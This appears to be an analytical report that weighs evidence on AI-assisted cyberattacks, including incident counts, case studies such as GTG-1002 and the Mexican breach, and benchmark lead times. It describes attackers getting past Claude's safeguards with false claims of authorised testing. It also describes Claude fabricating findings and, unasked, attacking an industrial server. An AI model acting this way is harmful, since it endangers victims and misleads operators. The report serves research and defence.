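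A confirmed entry can still depend on one organisation's account. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 are known only through an incident database. So at least 89 of the 146 confirmed entries lack a second publisher. This is hard to avoid when the proof is in a company's private logs, but it means outsiders can't check most of the ledger, however carefully Miessler grades it.

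Incident databases also filter what gets counted. The AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide* separates reports, which are evidence, from the incidents they describe, so ten articles about one attack should count as one incident. But the database relies on people submitting reports. MIT runs a tracker that sorts those reports with a language model, and its website warns users about both the reliance on submissions and the use of a model.

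The ledger also covers more than intrusions, including fraud with deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice. All five entries for 2023 and ten of the 27 for 2024 involve a faked face or voice, judging by their titles. Four of those ten are labelled as attempts. A romance scam that used AI-made pictures of Brad Pitt counts as one entry, as would a campaign that broke into fifty companies.

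Disclosures also come in batches. Eight of the 2024 entries describe attackers using ChatGPT, and the ledger dates five to February and three to October. Attackers probably used ChatGPT in other months too. If a developer published one long report instead of two, the monthly counts could change even if attackers did nothing differently.

Miessler announced the ledger on 18 November in the newsletter *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026). He wrote that he had built it over the previous few weeks and had certainly missed some cases and got others wrong. The newsletter's total is 286, three fewer than the site's. Because Miessler assembled all four years at once, he could apply the same rule to each of them. But in late 2026 a recent attack is easier to find than a short news item from 2023, which may explain part of the growth in the count.

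### Which way the count is wrong

The ledger's total is almost certainly too low. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If the same rate held for AI-assisted attacks, nearly seven would occur for each one reported. The ledger probably misses an even larger share, since it includes only attacks that were noticed, investigated for signs of AI and then published.

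Published counts could overstate or understate the yearly growth in AI-assisted attacks. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 such attacks every year, and investigators identify and publish 3% of them in one year and 6% in the next. The count doubles from 30 to 60 because investigators looked harder, although the number of attacks stayed the same. If attacks instead double to 2,000, but half of them now use open-weight models and leave no trace that anyone finds, investigators who publish 3% of the other 1,000 will still count 30.

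Attention to AI attacks grew in 2026. The FBI published its November alert during a run of technology outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere. Stanton (2026) explained in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX, to AI in general or to a cyberattack. The need for this clarification suggests that people now readily suspect AI when something breaks. Such suspicion can lead investigators to real cases they would once have missed, but it can also produce false ones.

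Many publishers sell protection against the attacks they describe. CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025, and Palmer's article presented this as a near-doubling of AI-enabled attacks. These are different measures, because if a gang uses AI in one of its 100 attacks, all 100 are attacks by an AI-enabled adversary.

Surveys of victims depend on the victims knowing whether attackers used AI and how much it helped. In CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, 84% of surveyed victims reported ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found in its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* that 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective. To know that, they would need some idea of how the same attack would have gone without AI. Professional investigators often can't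 establish whether attackers used AI at all, so these answers are better evidence of what victims believe than of what attackers did.

### Two claims that fell apart

The best-known overclaim is that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. It appeared in April 2025 in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Two of the four authors worked at Safe Security, which sells AI-based tools for measuring cyber risk.

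The paper's table lists eight ransomware groups as AI-enabled. Their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, which is 80.83% of the 2,811 attacks in the data. The figure therefore includes every attack by these groups, whether or not anyone had found AI in the attack.

The evidence about the groups was also poor. For four of the eight, including the largest, LockBit, the table cites advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) found that none of these advisories mention AI. Without those four groups, 565 attacks remain, or 20% of the total. More than half of these were by the Akira group. The source for Akira is an article headlined "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the period in question.

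The figure circulated for half a year. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic was based on comprehensive real-world data. Attacks "attributed to groups that use AI" had become attacks "powered by AI", a leap the original paper's summary had already made.

In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". MIT took it down by 31 October. MIT also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, and the second point is hard to dispute.

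Beaumont said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and several other security professionals said the same. This is decent evidence against a share of 80%, since people who handle ransomware for a living would probably notice something that common. It is much weaker evidence against 2%, because an attacker can use AI to write code or emails without leaving any sign of it.

In 2025, the security company ESET mistook PromptLock for the first AI-powered ransomware in use by criminals. The program did use a language model, but university researchers had made it, as Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reported. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), describes a prototype that could carry out the stages of a ransomware attack under controlled conditions with a modest open-weight model. The prototype did not include advanced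 ways of avoiding detection or the ability to move from one machine to another.

ESET identified the technology correctly but misjudged the situation, since no criminal or victim was involved. The prototype is evidence of what a model can do, so it belongs with the benchmark results. Counting it as misuse would have made the gap between capability and harm look smaller than it was.

### What the count can support

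If the publishers are telling the truth, the ledger's 146 confirmed entries are a reasonable lower bound on the number of known operations in which attackers used AI. The bound for intrusions is lower, because some entries are deepfake frauds or failed attempts. The ledger has 79 entries for 2026 in which AI itself did part of the work of the attack. Even if these included all 33 suspected entries, the other 46 would have confirmed or strong evidence of AI use.

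The change in kind also looks real, although its size is uncertain. In 2025, there were 13 entries in which AI did attack work and 67 in which it did not, compared with 79 and 98 in 2026. Publishers may have increasingly favoured attacks that AI ran alone, because these make better stories than attacks in which it corrected a phishing email. But for this preference alone to explain the change, an attack in which AI did the work would need to have become about four times as likely to get an entry, relative to one in which it only assisted. Deepfakes don't explain the change from 2024 either, since AI did attack work in none of that year's 27 entries, or in none of 17 if the ten involving faked faces and voices are removed.

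The count can't show what share of all attacks involve AI. Dividing the ledger's 80 entries for 2025 by the more than 31,000 security incidents in Verizon's latest data, which cover roughly the same period, gives about 0.3%. This treats every incident without an entry as free of AI, when in most cases nobody has published anything either way. The MIT Sloan paper made the opposite assumption about the groups it listed and arrived at 81%. For a credible estimate, investigators would have to examine a random sample of intrusions each year, checking each one for AI use in the same way. Even then, they would miss AI use that left no trace.

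## The intrusions of 2025 in which AI did part of the attack, and what followed

Individual cases can show how people and AI divided the work, which a count of attacks can't. In 2025, investigators described three cases in which AI carried out part of the attack itself. A criminal used AI to extort money, Russian hackers built it into malware, and Chinese spies ran much of a campaign through it. The Russian malware case has the best public evidence, but AI mattered least in it.

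### GTG-2002: one criminal, at least 17 organisations

Anthropic labels groups and individuals who misuse AI with the letters GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes GTG-2002, a single criminal who may have attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

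The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which lets Claude run commands as well as write code. Claude searched for weak entry points, collected passwords during live intrusions, and wrote malware disguised to evade antivirus software. It analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The criminal gave Claude a written guide to preferred methods and falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing.

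The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not lock any files. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 but were occasionally higher. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 0.3% of the $3 billion that victims of business email compromise reported losing in 2025. That comparison leaves out the cost of repairs and the harm to people whose medical records the criminal took.

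Anthropic is the only source for this account. The ransom notes and instructions in its report are simulated examples, so outsiders can't study the originals. Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ in emphasis, though both fit a semi-autonomous attack. In August, it wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, says GTG-2002 was discovered in June and stresses that people were still directing the operation. By then, Anthropic was presenting a newer case as a big step beyond it.

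### LAMEHUG: malware that called a language model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government authorities. The senders had hijacked accounts and posed as ministry officials. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the emails were meant to deliver a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. CERT-UA attributed the campaign, with medium confidence, to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the program PROMPTSTEAL and reports that Google noticed APT28 using it in June.

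The LAMEHUG malware got its commands from a language model, whereas malware normally contains the commands it will run. The program stored plain-English descriptions of the information to collect and sent them to the model, which returned the commands. It used an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commands gathered details about the victim's computer and copied documents. People did everything else. They chose the targets, sent the emails and wrote the program, including the descriptions. A competent programmer could also have written the commands in advance.

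It is unclear how much the hackers stole this way. Google lists the program as "observed in operations", but iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* points out that Google did not confirm that the calls to the model worked reliably. CrowdStrike found LAMEHUG no more effective than traditional malware.

The evidence that AI was involved is very good, however. CERT-UA and Google both analysed the malware, and its code contains the requests to the model. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, calls it the first known malware to build a language model into its attack in this way.

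Google listed LAMEHUG among five malware programs with new AI features in 2025. Google had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. The experimental ones were PromptLock, the university prototype that ESET mistook for criminal ransomware, and PROMPTFLUX, which was designed to have Google's Gemini rewrite its code to hide it from antivirus software. PROMPTFLUX's makers had switched that function off. FRUITSHELL, one of the three in real use, made the list because it contained text meant to fool AI-based security tools. The term "AI malware" therefore doesn't always mean that a model does part of the attack.

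### GTG-1002: the espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days while banning the accounts it found, and published its report on 13 November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

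The group again used Claude Code, but had built software around it that split an attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. The operators also disguised the purpose of the work to get Claude to cooperate.

An attack began when a person named a target. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested an exploit. A person then had to review its findings and approve the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened, and people authorised their use on particularly sensitive systems. Claude then searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value, and a person decided what to take. Claude kept detailed notes throughout so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams afterwards.

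Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of its requests. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, far more than a person could type. But it's hard to tell what the percentage measures. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter human times went with the shorter Claude times, and the longer with the longer, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole operation.

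Counting the preparation would raise the human share of the work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

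Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly 15% of its targets. Some coverage counted every target as breached. CyberScoop's article, for example, opens by saying that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

Claude also made things up and often overstated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* suggests that these errors may explain why so few attacks succeeded. That is possible, but nobody has published the same group's success rate without AI, and a 15% success rate could be good for a spy agency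 targeting large, well-protected organisations.

### The dispute over the evidence

Many security researchers disliked Anthropic's report. Their most common complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who had criticised MIT's ransomware figure two weeks earlier, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn complained that little of it was verifiable and that it left out which tools the hackers used and what information they took.

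The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published on 8 October. Volexity also concluded that hackers with suspected links to China were using language models. It inferred this from the pace and variety of the campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, whereas Anthropic could read the attackers' requests and so had much better evidence that AI was involved. But Volexity published technical evidence, which gave outsiders more to check than Anthropic's report did.

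Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. This answers the complaint that defenders got no help, at least for those organisations, but it does less to increase public confidence in the account because the recipients don't have to disclose what they found. MITRE ATT&CK now lists the campaign, but its entry cites Anthropic's own reports and so adds no independent confirmation.

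Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open-weight models, so LeCun was not neutral either. The Stack also recalled that in 2024, Anthropic's security chief had to back away from a claim that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities, after a researcher showed that the model seemed to have invented the vulnerability in his example.

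Anthropic benefits when people think its AI is powerful, which is a reason to doubt words like "unprecedented" and perhaps the 80 to 90% figure. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign took place, because Anthropic also admitted that spies had got past its safeguards and that Claude had given them false results, both of which make its product look worse.

Beaumont also objected that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that existing security products can detect. Anthropic agrees about the tools, reporting that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source ones and that the custom work went into connecting them to Claude. Beaumont's objection is a good argument against the claim that Claude invented new kinds of attack, but a weaker one against the claim that the campaign mattered, because a spy agency that can do ten people's work with fewer people can go after more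 targets, even with old tools. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools. Anthropic's estimate of a ten-person team only partly answers this harder question, because it does not separate the savings due to Claude from those due to ordinary automation.

Some people found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when Chinese models were available and Anthropic was likely to notice. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought they might have wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job, but there is no public evidence for either explanation. Klein based the attribution on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of nine to six, with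 weekends and a Chinese holiday off. Working hours are easy to fake, and Klein said he could not disclose everything.

The campaign probably happened roughly as Anthropic described it, since the company had the logs and similar cases soon followed. Anthropic is still the only source for the exact percentage and the attribution to China.

### The Mexican government breach

The evidence for the next big case came from outside the AI companies. From December 2025 to February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help attack Mexican government agencies. The Israeli company Gambit Security found the conversations with Claude in material the attacker had left publicly accessible online. It announced the breach on 25 February and published its detailed findings in April. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, Gambit attributes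 the attack to a single, unidentified person and does not believe that a foreign government was involved.

Claude at first warned the attacker about signs of malicious intent and refused some requests, but the attacker got past its safeguards, and Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker set the goal of collecting as many government employees' identities as possible and asked Claude where else to find them. When Claude got stuck, the attacker turned to ChatGPT (Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026)). OpenAI said its tools had refused to help, but Gambit says they gave advice, and a second security company found that they had processed stolen data. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI's models refused some requests and answered others that looked harmless.

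Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data from nine agencies, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records cannot represent 195 million different individuals.

The attacker also got into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, examines this part of the attack using more than 350 files that Gambit had recovered, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any. The attacker asked Claude only to explore the network, but Claude found a server connected to the industrial side, identified it as an important target and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the utility's industrial systems. Dragos concluded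 that Claude used known techniques but cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours.

Gambit had a commercial reason to seek publicity, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it revealed the breach. But Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, and OpenAI banned accounts too, so there is little doubt that the attacker used their models. The size of the theft is less certain. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems, and SC Media reports that the tax authority and the electoral institute also dismissed the claims. Nobody can resolve this dispute from the AI companies' logs, and an agency that finds no breach may have missed it.

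### The method spreads

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's method had spread from spies to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, and that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

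| Case | Attackers | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies | Over 20 organisations targeted; more than 300,000 national identity records taken from a North African agency |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider; data on about 200 organisations taken through another |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records taken |
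| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | 26 gigabytes taken from one victim, with $1.5–2.5 million sought for it |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | At least four websites breached; about 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions |

None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The report includes indicators of compromise for several cases, so other organisations can check parts of it, which they could not do with the public report on GTG-1002. Anthropic says these are the most notable cases it found, not typical ones.

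In May 2026, Google reported that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop, the first such case it knew of. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented this.

### Agents in late 2026

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that it had found an AI system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The operators spoke Russian, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The system studied software updates to find the flaws they fixed, then built exploits to use against computers whose owners had not yet installed the updates. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes this as having no human in the loop.

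People were still involved in the wider operation. Someone set up the system, and the operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that the server also held stolen data and other hacking tools, and that Google did not disclose the number of victims. The stolen data shows that the operators had broken into something, but not that exploit_agent did it alone. There is good evidence of autonomous exploitation, but not of a fully autonomous attack that runs from choosing the target to stealing the data.

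Ten days later, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Four of the attacks succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the attackers are unknown and the victims have not been named. The agency mentioned ARTEX (the tool in the FBI's November alert) and the similar CyberStrikeAI only as examples of such tools.

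Four out of five is not a reliable success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. The agency had said in its first notice, two days earlier, that the agents got in every time, and it has not explained why the count changed. The Swiss cases are still useful evidence because a government confirmed them, and because Italian and British agencies described similar attacks the same week. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which took online services down.

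CyberStrikeAI was made for penetration testing, in which organisations pay someone to attack their systems and find weaknesses, but it was open source, so criminals could use it too. The security company TrendAI examined three servers that hackers had used against targets in Japan, and found that the hackers' use of AI varied widely between them (The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026)). On one server, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents and tested weaknesses at at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, in a short period in October. On another, a person led the attack and used a language model for planning and tools. On the third, an experienced hacker used AI only to write tools and scripts.

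The most automated of these intrusions was not clearly the most harmful. TrendAI describes the 19 organisations as targets of "validation activity", meaning the platform checked whether weaknesses were real. TrendAI does not establish that the platform stole anything from all of them. In the human-led attack, the hacker took land and business records, passwords and emails from a server that still had its default login details.

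Microsoft described a faster intrusion at an unnamed internet provider on 1 December. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the attacker was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The attacker also took control of three more servers within 13 minutes. The compromised machines communicated with a server running CyberStrikeAI, but The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that this doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work. The constant adjustments after failures are a better sign of AI than the speed, but neither shows how much of the work the AI did.

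The company that owned CyberStrikeAI discontinued it in late November because of the abuse. The attacker in the Microsoft case had already switched to a modified version of ARTEX.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The clearest change in autonomy is that people stopped approving some steps in the middle of an attack. In GTG-1002, Claude had to wait for permission before breaking in. A year later, exploit_agent went from a software update to an attempted break-in without anyone directing each step. In most cases where investigators could tell, people still chose the targets and decided what to do with stolen data. Nobody has published enough about the Swiss attacks or the attack on the internet provider to say with confidence where they fall between semi-autonomous and autonomous.

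Attackers also came to need less skill to run a large campaign. The hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign was building the framework, which took people with technical expertise. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download public tools such as PentAGI that do much of the same job. A lone activist and a group with two undergraduates then ran campaigns that Anthropic believes would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The change was uneven, though. GTG-2002 was already one person in 2025, and at least one of the hackers in Japan was a veteran who used AI sparingly.

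The attackers' methods changed much less. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". TrendAI compared the work to looking for unlocked doors. The zero-day exploit Google found in May and the previously unknown flaws GTG-10007 discovered in security products are exceptions, but such cases may become more common.

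The number of victims and the amount of stolen data both grew. GTG-2002 affected perhaps 17 organisations, while one ShinyHunters affiliate, using AI agents for nearly all the work, reached the data of about 200 by breaking into a single software company. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a small group using widely available AI tools had broken into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. These totals aren't directly comparable, because some count organisations and another counts firewalls, and stolen records vary in value. Few of the cases include a figure for money lost, so the growth in financial damage can't be estimated reliably. Most of the known harm in both years was stolen data. The attempt on the Monterrey water utility's industrial systems failed, and one group's claim that it could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes is unconfirmed.

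## Setting benchmark milestones beside intrusions

In September 2025, Anthropic caught Chinese spies using Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign. Almost seven months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Judging by those dates, the milestone came too late to serve as a warning. Other pairs of dates lead to the opposite conclusion, so a fair test needs a fixed rule for pairing milestones with attacks.

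### Lead times for six pairs

Measuring a lead time takes five steps:

1. Fix the milestone, including the score and the number of attempts.
2. Date it by the release of the first model that passes, even if testers published the result months later.
3. Decide which kind of misuse the milestone should precede.
4. Find the first confirmed case of that misuse, and use the date of detection if investigators have given one.
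5. Subtract the milestone's date from the date of the case.

Both dates may be later than the true ones. The real lead time is longer if an older model could have passed with a better scaffold, and shorter if an earlier attack went unnoticed.

Two milestones date from 2024. *Cybench* (2024), which introduced the 40-task CTF benchmark, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic that June, solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance. No model could solve a task without guidance if the fastest human team had needed more than 11 minutes. In August 2024, a team in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported that its AI system had found and repaired a flaw in the database program SQLite. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, cites that result in *The AI Security Landscape* as an early point on a long trend. The SQLite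 milestone is dated by the team's report because the ability belonged to a whole system, not to one newly released model.

| Milestone | Date | Matching misuse | First confirmed case | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model solves 17.5% of Cybench | June 2024 | AI runs commands during live intrusions | June 2025 (GTG-2002) | +12 months |
| An AI system finds a flaw in widely used software | August 2024 | An attacker has a zero-day exploit that AI helped develop | May 2026 (Google's report) | +21 months |
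| Models begin to solve expert-level CTF tasks | April 2025 | AI finds and exploits weaknesses, with people approving the break-in | September 2025 (GTG-1002) | +5 months |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | February 2026 | AI does most of the work in an operation against large organisations | September 2025 (GTG-1002) | −5 months |
| Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones | April 2026 | AI works its way through an organisation's network | September 2025 (GTG-1002) | −7 months |
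| Mythos Preview gains full control in ExploitBench cases | April 2026 | AI turns software updates into exploits | November 2026 (exploit_agent) | +7 months |

Progress on CTF challenges came 5 to 12 months before the 2025 intrusions in which AI did part of the attack. OpenAI's High declaration and the first complete run of The Last Ones came 5 and 7 months after the September campaign. However, half of the lead times in the table depend on GTG-1002, so they are not independent of one another.

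The 21-month lead time for zero-day exploits may be an overestimate. The group Anthropic calls GTG-10007, which CyberScoop describes as "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates", also found previously unknown flaws between December 2025 and August 2026. If it found them in December, the lead time was 16 months.

The closest match is between ExploitBench and exploit_agent. ExploitBench gives the model the patch that fixed a flaw, and exploit_agent also worked from patches. But Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, so the Russian-speaking operators probably used a different model. They may also have needed less skill than the benchmark requires, since many programs are easier to exploit than Chrome.

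### Why the range milestones came late

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, two weeks after it detected GTG-1002. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* calls the model the best yet at CTF challenges, but the model failed to get anything valuable out of five simulated networks. Anthropic saw this as a "critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous operations from start to finish.

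When the campaign became public, *baybar's shortform*, a series of forum posts, argued that the system card would have led readers to think such an attack was not yet possible. The spies must also have used a model older than Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's older models scored lower. One reply was that the spies didn't need advanced skills, because standard hacking tools are easy to run and many targets are weak. Another was that Anthropic may have known about the campaign when it wrote the card but not counted it as mostly autonomous, because people approved the key steps.

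The card would have given the wrong impression to readers who wanted to know whether spies could already use Claude to break into companies. Its conclusion was about catastrophic attacks, so GTG-1002, which was not a catastrophe, did not contradict it. The card also noted that a model might help state hackers while producing only a small part of an attack. But Anthropic's safety policy had no capability threshold for cybersecurity, so no score could have triggered stronger safeguards.

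A person can make up for a model's unreliability without doing any hacking. Suppose an attack has 12 steps and a model succeeds at each one 85% of the time. Working alone, it completes 14% of its attacks (0.85¹²). If a person checks each step and has the model retry once after a failure, the success rate per step rises to 97.75%, and the model completes 76% of its attacks. This assumes that the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. A model may repeat a mistake about how a system works, although the person can also give it a hint. GTG-1002's operators checked Claude's work in this way because Claude often produced false reports of success.

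The software used with a model can also improve its performance. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who worked with Anthropic on its simulated networks, had built a tool, Incalmo, that improves models' performance on them. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 without it, giving the model only an ordinary command line, while the spies had built their own framework. Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

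Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) supports this explanation. It examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a weak indicator of how dangerous an attacker was. GTG-1002 used 30, and numerous medium-risk attackers used about as many. The most lasting difference was that higher-risk attackers built software that let the model link the stages of an attack with little human input.

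Attackers can now download such software. Miessler also keeps an index of 154 freely available AI hacking frameworks. Investigators have seen 14 of them in real attacks, by 26 groups, and have tied 7 to confirmed breaches.

Attackers can also choose easy targets, whereas a model in a cyber range has to attack the network it is given. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose AI agents began attacking more than 1,200 websites on 25 September 2026. They broke into the websites of about 100 companies, a success rate of roughly 8%. The hacker spent about $5,000 on AI, or $50 per breach. A model that failed 92% of the time would look weak on a benchmark, but it was useful to this hacker at that price.

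AI doesn't always help attackers. In a July 2026 case described in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the attacks that AI ran alone failed because they could not get past login checks. The hacker then attacked by hand and stole data.

The lead time for The Last Ones depends on which of these cases counts as a match. AISI tested a model working alone, so a strict match could require an attack in which nobody intervened after the start. The best candidate is then the website campaign, which Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) attributes to a Chinese-speaking hacker. That gives a lead time of about plus six months, but the match is still loose because breaking into a website is much less than taking over a company network. The milestone came too late to warn that people would use AI to get through networks,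 though it may have been an early warning that AI would do so alone.

### Do scores and intrusions grow in proportion?

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, which is growth of about 5.9-fold a year. Miessler's ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents*, has 80 entries for 2025, including 13 in which AI did part of the attack itself. Scaling up the first 321 days of 2026 to a full year gives about 201 entries, including about 90 in which AI did part of the attack.

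| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, AISI's November 2025 estimate | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Time horizon, AISI's February 2026 estimate | 5.9-fold | 4.7 months |
| All ledger entries, 2024 to 2025 | 3.0-fold | 7.7 months |
| All ledger entries, 2025 to 2026 | 2.5-fold | 9.0 months |
| Entries in which AI did attack work, 2025 to 2026 | 6.9-fold | 4.3 months |

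Attacks in which AI did some of the work appear to have grown about as fast as the February time horizon, but growth in the total number of entries matches the November estimate just as well. With two estimates of progress and two counts of incidents, some match is unsurprising, so these matches don't establish that attacks grow in proportion to AI capability.

The 6.9-fold figure is also very uncertain. If attacks turn up at random, a count of 13 is compatible with an underlying rate of 7 to 22 a year, so the growth could be between 4-fold and 13-fold. The periods don't match either. AISI's trend ends in February 2026, and the models released that spring were well above it.

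Even a precise match would prove little. The ledger's four yearly totals, with 2026 scaled up to a full year, correlate at 0.94 with the calendar year, so they would correlate strongly with almost anything that rose steadily from 2023 to 2026. There is also no reason to expect a model that can handle tasks six times as long to cause six times as many attacks.

### Evidence that would be stronger

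A jump soon after a particular release would be harder to explain by general growth. Defenders saw something similar. Epoch AI found that in April 2026, the month Mythos Preview was released, the 21 organisations using it recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, although free credit to search for them may explain part of the rise.

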